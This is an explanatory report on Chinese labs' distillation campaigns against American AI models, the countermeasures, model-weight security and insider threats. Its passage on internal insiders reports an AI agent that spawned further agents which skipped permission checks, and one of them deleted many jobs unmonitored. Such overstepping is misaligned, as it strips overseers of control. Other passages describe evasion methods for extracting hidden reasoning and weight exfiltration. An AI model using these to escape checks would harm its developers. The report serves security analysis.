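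### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic named the three laboratories behind the 24,000 false accounts as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to them, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mainly on programming by AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

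Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from network addresses, details attached to the requests, and matches with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Spread over a month, that is 22 a day, which a programmer could easily get through in a morning. If Anthropic had capped every account at 1,000 exchanges, the average false account would not have reached the cap, and the accounts together could still have collected up to 24 million exchanges. A cap might have stopped the busiest accounts, but the operators could replace them. Anthropic described a single network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the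 distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Investigators look for similarities across accounts because a single prompt can look ordinary. One of the prompts Anthropic saw asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete and transparent reasoning. A student might well write that, but tens of thousands of variations on it, from hundreds of accounts with the same payment details and timing, are much harder to explain innocently.

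OpenAI had made its own accusation earlier in February, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI gave the same warning as Anthropic about lost safeguards. It also said that recent campaigns had moved from just collecting answers to combining the generation of training data with large-scale cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. Google reported similar activity in the same period, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to a Senate committee.

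The campaigns grew during 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on activity between December 2025 and August 2026, accused seven Chinese laboratories of such campaigns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the largest figure, more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. They came from about 3,500 accounts, an average of some 43,000 each, so a limit on exchanges per account might have caught this campaign. Anthropic instead linked the accounts by the fixed prompt they all used to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

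Exame also reports that Anthropic attributed over 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about eighty times the total it had reported for the company in February. DeepSeek and Moonshot had apparently changed their method as well. Anthropic alleged that they passed some of their customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers, and kept Claude's answers as training data. In Moonshot's case, these customers saw Claude's answers and believed that they came from Kimi. Customers' questions lack the repetitive wording that makes a bulk campaign easy to detect. They can also contain private information, which the customers did not know they were sending to an American company.

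Laboratories can also buy the data. Many people in China use Claude through resellers known as "transfer stations", which route requests through servers or accounts abroad and can therefore record both the questions and the answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that some resellers sell these records for training. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September findings included laboratories that had bought such transcripts. A laboratory that buys records needs no account of its own, so Anthropic would see only programmers and students doing ordinary work, and could stop the trade only by finding the reseller.

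### The September 2026 advisory

The US government accused China of industrial-scale distillation in a White House memo in April. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made far more specific allegations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The NSA is the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications intelligence, and CISA is the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

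The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which American models each had used. They alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot, for instance, allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

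According to the agencies, the companies reached the models in several ways at once. They bought access directly from the American developers, through cloud providers, or through aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and strip out details about the user. They also used transfer stations, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to find out whether a provider had started to degrade them.

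The agencies concluded that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, so that the data would be worth less, and sharing information with other developers, cloud providers and aggregators, because each sees only part of a campaign.

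The advisory describes methods and targets in detail, but gives little of the evidence an outsider would need to check most of these allegations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction, and that the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns is an inference. The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work is also an inference, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much effort the companies put into collecting answers, but to show that the answers mattered more than the companies' own data, chips and research, the agencies would need to compare models trained with and without those answers.

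The agencies' dates are also confused. They say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the first V3 came out in December 2024, and Am I Stronger Yet?'s *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, written days after R1's release, confirms that R1 followed a month later. Most of the twelve models came out after that. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

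The agencies most likely meant later versions. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for about a year, and Epoch AI's release table dates DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1 December 2025, late enough for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to have contributed. But this doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, because the advisory itself describes R1 as released in early 2025, and its "mid-2025" cut-off is too early for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whichever DeepSeek version the agencies meant.

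The list is least useful for assessing the allegation that matters most to DeepSeek's reputation, which is that it built the original R1 by copying OpenAI's reasoning. The obvious source would have been o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, but o1 is not on the list. Separate support for the allegation comes from a 2025 House committee report cited by Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded by former Trump officials. The report found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1.

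Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A company can train on that model without creating a false account or evading a regional restriction, so including it suggests that the agencies did not separate permitted use from forbidden use when they compiled the lists.

### Replies from China, and the accusers' own position

PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April memo "pure slander". An embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. Reuters reports that when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard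 technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

Distillation is standard practice. CNAS (2026) notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and that OpenAI sells tools for customers to distil its models into their own. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3. Lambert, who worked on that model, recalls that American academics and small developers used to worry a great deal about the clauses against training competing models, and that nobody took action against the small developers who might have broken them.

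The companies making the accusations also need customers to pay for expensive models instead of choosing cheap imitations. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation and treat it as severely as breaches of the chip controls. Anthropic also uses its findings to defend those controls, arguing that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress comes from copying and so does not show that the controls have failed.

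The complaint that American companies trained on other people's work is taken seriously in China, where few researchers think it wrong to train on American models, The Economist reports. This helps explain why China's government has felt little pressure at home to stop the practice. The complaint doesn't excuse the stolen credit cards and false identities that Anthropic alleged in September, or make Anthropic's traffic records less accurate.

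### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Estimates of how much Chinese models have gained from training on American models' answers differ sharply, partly because nobody outside the Chinese laboratories can compare a model trained on those answers with the same model trained without them. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

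The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes the strongest case that Chinese developers are copying American models. It argues that the best Chinese models have consistently been a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and that a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation does. The gap has been consistent, but other kinds of imitation would also produce it. Chinese developers can read about a technique that has worked in America, or buy specialised training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, and treats distillation as only one way of doing it.

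The most careful estimate of how far distillation narrows the American lead comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as described by ChinaTalk. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then used the available experiments on distillation, including DeepSeek's with R1, to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

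That would leave a gap of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured. But this estimate leaves no room for anything else that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, such as published research, stolen secrets or their own work on efficiency. If these are worth even a month or two, either American laboratories' computing power should have put them more than 13 months ahead, or distillation recovers less than 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's author suspects the first, and puts the real gap about two months wider than Epoch's because American companies often hold back their best models for months before release.

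Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reached a similar result. He told The Economist that the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

Lambert is more sceptical. He thought the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. The equivalent training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and he accepted that the Moonshot and MiniMax total could meaningfully improve a model. But he doubted that distillation was a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. He was writing before the summer campaigns. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion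 tokens, about ten times the total for Moonshot and MiniMax.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models, because doing so would help it catch up but make it hard to get ahead. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This is some evidence that distillation matters, since Zhang had no interest in exaggerating its effect. However, The Information reported that ByteDance also wanted to avoid angering the White House, and one company's experience cannot show how large the effect is.

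All of these estimates concern how quickly Chinese models catch up, not whether the copies are as good as the originals. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in the April memo that the copies did not reproduce the full performance of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes a related warning that such models only appear to match American capabilities, at a fraction of the cost.

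### Whether the defences work

The American companies have concentrated on protecting the chain of thought. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three ways in which Anthropic's measures work. The first is to restrict the movement of reasoning between accounts and models. The service needs a model's earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and attackers had found ways to feed this protected material back in and make a model reveal it. Anthropic therefore stopped older Claude models, which have weaker protection, from reading the reasoning of newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning.

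Anthropic uses two classifiers, programs trained to recognise a certain kind of text, to look for requests meant to draw out the model's reasoning. It also links suspicious accounts and bans them, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

OpenAI tested its safeguards with automated attackers that kept changing their approach to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. This is good evidence that the new safeguards block this method, though Chinese laboratories may find approaches that OpenAI's automated attackers did not.

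Anthropic's figure counts only what it recognises distillers taking from its own platform, a limitation that better engineering would not remove. If a campaign disguises itself so well that Anthropic no longer detects it, the count falls just as it would if the campaign had stopped. KultureGeek adds that the figure does not show whether distillers have moved to other companies' models.

Even a 99% fall in harvested data may leave a useful amount. If the number of exchanges fell in the same proportion, a 90% cut to Alibaba's campaign would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as all three laboratories together collected, according to Anthropic's February findings. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to triple its small model's mathematics score. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than that, so the cut would still hinder distillation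 but not end it.

Distillers can also train a model without access to the hidden reasoning. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Hiding the reasoning gives the least protection in programming, because the customer can see an AI agent edit files and run tests on their machine. A distiller can record every step, check whether the resulting code works, and train on the successful cases. MiniMax's campaign mainly targeted programming, and Alibaba's also targeted software engineering. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards.

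The Economist reports that the defences might also cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, since many distillers are paying customers. The classifiers also wrongly block some legitimate requests, though Anthropic puts the share below 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A company that sends a million ordinary requests a day could therefore have up to 1,000 blocked, and might have to pay for them.

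The agencies' second recommendation, unlike blocking, would not alert the customer. Companies would give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account. The agencies would make an exception for legitimate researchers, whom companies should inform. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

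When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its measures against distillation were visible to the user. But it also introduced hidden limits on a related activity, using Claude to develop competing models, and estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind, and was uneasy about the justification.

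There are early signs that the defences have had an effect in China. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited a report by The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with the hidden reasoning of American models, and an estimate that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months. But the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month, and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, had reportedly delayed new models because of reduced access to advanced chips. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the protection of American answers and how much to the shortage of chips.

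## Could a model's weights or a laboratory's secrets be stolen?

As American companies make it harder to copy a model through its answers, rivals have more to gain by stealing the model itself. Anthropic expects weights to become a more attractive target as distillation defences and stricter customer checks close the other routes, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's summary on ai.rud.is of the risk report the company published that month.

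### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, whereas distillation produces a student model that imitates only part of what the original can do. The thief also avoids spending the billions of dollars that, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), developers invest in training the most powerful models. The thief could then use the stolen model to generate unlimited training data, including the full word probabilities and hidden reasoning that its owner keeps from customers.

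A thief who stole a model's weights would leave most of its safeguards behind. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its skill at hacking. The two have the same weights, and the difference lies in the classifiers, which are separate. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 and could train away any remaining refusals.

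The thief would still need chips to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 13 chips, and an operator would probably use two servers with eight chips each. The Chinese vendor who described typical orders of 200 or 300 smuggled chips was selling enough in each order to run a dozen copies. That many copies would serve an intelligence agency or a team of hackers well. A company that tried to sell the model to the public would risk somebody recognising it.

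### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for laboratory security comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) identified 38 routes by which attackers might reach a model's weights, in nine categories that range from simple tricks on employees to a military takeover of the site. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and estimated how likely each class was to succeed by each route. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a known kind of flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state hackers would have more than an 80% chance.

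RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level, a set of measures meant to stop that class.

| Level | Attackers the measures should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

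RAND offered the levels as guidelines and did not suggest that governments should enforce them. It also listed urgent steps, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. In May 2024, it judged that companies could feasibly take all of these steps within a year but had not widely adopted any of them.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out how a company could reach the third level. It lists 262 security controls, adapted from the catalogue kept by NIST, the US standards agency, to address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible for criminals or insiders. RAND thinks a company could phase in the controls within six to twelve months. Even at twelve months, the company would have to install about five new controls a week, and test and maintain each one.

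The top level is much further off. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is meant for data centres that could plausibly withstand attackers who have a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. In its 2024 study, RAND warned that some of the measures needed against such attackers were not yet feasible.

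### Kinds of protection

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it protects its weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4. These measures, called ASL-3, are designed to protect against thieves without state backing. Despite the similar name, RAND's SL3 belongs to a separate scheme.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, several of which limit who can reach the weights. A second employee has to approve each request for access, so a single dishonest or deceived person cannot gain access alone. Staff log in with a physical key, which a fake login page cannot copy, and only from devices the company manages. Those with special privileges in the company's cloud systems have to identify themselves again every hour. If somebody steals their credentials, the system rejects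 requests from outside approved networks.

Other controls limit what an intruder could do after getting in. Anthropic employees' computers run only software the company has approved. The company separates its more sensitive systems from the rest, so breaking into one does not give access to the others, and technical rules prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside its perimeter. Automated monitoring looks for unusual activity across these systems.

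RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. This helps when a company runs its model on another company's machines, as is common. Anthropic, for example, provides Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. Serving customers from many data centres conflicts with RAND's advice to keep weights in a few closely watched places. Anthropic expects the number of exposed points to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

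The cap on outgoing data is the easiest control to check with arithmetic. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example is 8 trillion bits. If the company lets only 1 megabit per second leave the system that holds the weights, copying the whole model out would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 megabits per second, a speed that many homes have, it would take about 22 hours. Anthropic says its weights run to several terabytes, and a three-terabyte model would take three times as long.

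The same cap also limits legitimate traffic. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 customers reading answers at 50 tokens a second each. A research system could operate within that limit, but a data centre that serves the public needs a much wider connection, which weakens the protection. The delay is useful only if somebody notices the transfer while it is happening. A cap also does nothing to stop a person walking out with a disk, so companies need the approvals and the guards as well.

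### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, attributed the rating to two people familiar with security assessments of the companies, but could not verify it. At that level, both companies could probably keep out most criminals, but not a government's best hackers.

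Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, went a little further and said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to the Free Press Journal (2026).

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision, since an outsider can easily miss a control or credit one that does not work. It matters less for the main finding, which Anthropic had already conceded. In its August risk report, the company said its protections were not meant to stop skilled insiders or state hackers using previously unknown methods, and that no leading developer met the standard of protecting against them.

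Anthropic's definition of the insiders it excludes also supports Rosen. These "sophisticated insiders" are people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so they include the employees best placed to take the weights. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025; until then it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The second-person approval still applies to these employees, but Anthropic does not promise that it would stop them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company that excludes the best-placed ones would struggle to claim the whole level.

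Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, that countering state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that this was a matter of national security that required companies and government to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company said in its reply what level of security it believed it had reached.

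No theft of either company's weights is publicly known. The Israeli news site ynet notes in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that anyone had stolen the models. But a theft might not come to light, because the owner would still have all its files, and a spy agency that ran a stolen model for its own staff would have no reason to tell anyone. The distillation campaigns are slightly better evidence. They suggest that Chinese laboratories do not have Claude's weights, since a laboratory that had them would hardly need thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers. Intelligence services, however, might have the weights and not share them.

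An incident in April 2026 suggests that Anthropic can contain intrusions quickly but may depend on outsiders to detect them. A few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's strongest. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks but never reached its weights, customers' data or the company's core networks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

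In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If the law required companies to report every such incident to a regulator, the regulator would know whether the lack of public cases meant that companies had detected no thefts. It would still not hear of thefts that companies had missed.

### The cost in speed

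Rosen recommends that the companies isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Each of these measures takes time from people building models. A researcher on an isolated network cannot download software until somebody has inspected it. Access requests also need approval. If 300 researchers each made four requests a day and each request took a colleague five minutes, approvals would take 100 working hours a day, the full time of about a dozen people.

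According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody had allowed it. Most teams met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, and Anthropic still launched Claude Fable 5 in June.

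The company is now delaying the training of its next model by about six weeks, partly to improve security, ynet also reports. Epoch AI put the average gap between Chinese and American models at seven months, and six weeks is about a fifth of that. Measured only by its effect on the American lead, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a current model being stolen by more than 20 percentage points. This comparison is crude. It overstates the loss if the thief lacks the computing power to train a successor, because the stolen model would become outdated and the thief would fall behind again. It also leaves out the harm hackers could do with a stolen model.

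The company that slows down bears the whole burden, while its rivals share the benefit. A thief who finds one laboratory too well defended can also turn to another with a similar model, so a single careful company does little to stop the technology from spreading. This is the best argument for a common rule. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Anthropic's policy reflects the same reasoning. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, including protection against insiders up to the chief executive, but keeps that separate from what it will do alone. He doubts that the policy will make Anthropic follow its own recommendation. Now that the US export control on weights has lapsed,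 protection depends mostly on companies' own precautions and the ordinary laws against theft.

### The Ding case, and an older one from the chip industry

While working as a software engineer at Google, Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential documents about the design of the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. He was also building AI companies in China, and told investors in Beijing that he could reproduce Google's system. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, well over a year after the copying began. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that prosecutors allege a Chinese AI start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about the time he started copying.

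In early 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Theft of trade secrets means taking them to profit someone other than their owner. Economic espionage is more serious, and requires that the thief meant the secrets to help a foreign government or knew that they would. The Cipher Brief calls this the first American conviction for economic espionage over AI. Its article, an opinion piece by people who sell secure communications systems, treats the case as part of a single strategy directed from the top of China's Communist Party, which a verdict on one man cannot prove.

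Ding took documents describing how to make thousands of chips work together, but no model weights. This knowledge is useful to a country that has trouble buying chips and needs to get the most from those it has.

The chip industry has already dealt with this kind of theft. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) pleaded guilty in a US court to stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and paid a $60 million fine. Engineers had left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC and taken confidential files with them. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company with state backing. In 2024 an American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua of related charges because prosecutors had not proved their case. Long before that, the Commerce Department had cut the company off from American chip-making machines.

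Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still needs the equipment to build the chips, whereas AI is code that a thief can use quickly. A government can therefore limit the damage from a stolen chip design by withholding the equipment, but with AI it can withhold only computing power, which thieves can smuggle or rent.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

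Weights are a large file in a known place, but the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better are scattered across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. An employee can pass some of this knowledge on in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its 2024 framework for protecting weights to cover this knowledge. It identifies 44 routes by which the knowledge might leak and, like the earlier framework, proposes five levels of protection.

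The data cap that slows the theft of weights would not stop someone from sending out a new training method. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes 93 days to transfer, but a page of notes explaining the method is only about three kilobytes and takes a fortieth of a second. Any cap that still allowed people to send email would let the page through.

Some of these secrets may now be dangerous in themselves. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking, diplomacy and government systems, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The discoveries concern the mathematical problems on which some encryption depends. Someone who stole such a method might not need the model that found it or the computing power to run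 that model.

### Lawful departures and open publication

Most know-how leaves laboratories legally. California, where many of the big AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can resign from one company and start at a rival the next week. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited developers from OpenAI with reported offers of up to nine figures. These developers could take their general skills with them, such as knowing how to design an experiment or find the fault in a failing training run, but they could not lawfully take files or use confidential details of OpenAI's methods.

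It is much less clear what counts as theft when a person carries knowledge in her memory than when she copies a file. A researcher may remember that her old company spent a month of computing on an approach that failed. If she steers her new team away from it, she saves them that month, yet she has copied nothing and may not think of what she knows as a secret. Trade-secret law can in principle cover what a person remembers, but an employer would find such a case very hard to prove.

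Companies also publish research. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean worked at Google when they published their paper on knowledge distillation in 2015. Google patented the method, but the paper made public how it works. A Chinese laboratory steals no secret when it learns a technique from an American paper or hires a former employee of an American company for their general skills. Estimates of how much China gains by theft are too high if they include these cases.

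### Secrecy inside the companies

Laboratories have responded by telling their own staff less. OpenAI practises "information tenting", in which only certain employees may see the details of a sensitive project and discuss them, and only in certain places. By mid-2025 it had added fingerprint scanners and blocked its computers from making outside connections without approval, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. The company cited Chinese rivals as the reason, while Wilkins suspected that Meta's recruiting mattered as much; the same measures would help against either.

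*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times feature on how AI companies guard against spying. Meta's most advanced AI group works in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI agent with nearly 24 years' service runs its corporate security. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence services to watch for risks among its own staff. In a filing with the US financial regulator, it disclosed that people using false identities have applied for jobs at the company and that it expects more of them. It also warned that governments or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. These fears are reasonable, given that somebody planted a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, as Constantin notes.

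Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that stopping every insider was nearly impossible without a camera constantly on employees. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, suggested that companies start by listing their confidential data and who can reach it. He added that the FBI would brief them on the threats they face. Rosen wants the government to share classified assessments as well.

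Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether AI systems are safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems to check the models and safeguards. But each additional person with access increases the risk of theft, and the April incident began with outside contractors. Without outside evaluators, a company would be harder to steal from, but the public would have to rely on the company's claims about safety.

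Insiders now include AI agents, because companies give them wide access to internal systems. Anthropic says it must guard against its own models breaking out as well as against outsiders breaking in. Its August report described an agent that an employee had set to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. The monitoring system did not cover the employee's activity. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared, so it might not have noticed if the agent had quietly copied something instead. The company thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm it.

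### Suspicion and its side effects

Security efforts aimed at China easily become suspicion of people with Chinese names. The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended it in 2022, after scientists and civil-rights groups complained that it treated researchers of Chinese origin as suspects. Several of its cases against academics had collapsed. The fear behind such programmes has some basis, since authoritarian governments do press their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home. But many researchers in American laboratories were born in China and almost none of them have done what Ding did, so a person's origin is a very poor guide to who will steal.

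Suspicion can also cause the loss it is meant to prevent. In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. A laboratory that makes its Chinese-born researchers feel unwelcome risks losing them too, and they can lawfully take all their general skill with them.

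Some of the better protections apply to everyone, so the company does not have to guess who is disloyal. Examples are requiring two people to approve access to the weights and checking the identity of all new staff. Identity checks also address the false applicants whom Anthropic reports, whose papers may show any nationality.

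## Which armed forces and armed groups benefit, and by how much?

Chips, copied models and know-how add to military power only when an armed force uses them, and outsiders rarely see that happen. Most of the public evidence concerns China, whose armed forces advertise many of their purchases. A tender (a notice inviting suppliers to bid) shows that a military unit wanted something, and a signed contract shows that a supplier promised it. Delivery records, test results or observed operations could show that the goods arrived and worked, but such evidence is scarce.

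### American chips in Chinese military laboratories

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to move to "intelligentised warfare", in which AI helps officers collect information, choose targets and direct units. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that China was trying to get round American controls to obtain advanced Nvidia chips for this purpose, because Chinese processors still lagged behind. That is an official's claim about what the PLA wants. The chips would not go into the weapons themselves; Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute told Bloomberg that armies would use them to speed up research and run targeting and data-management systems.

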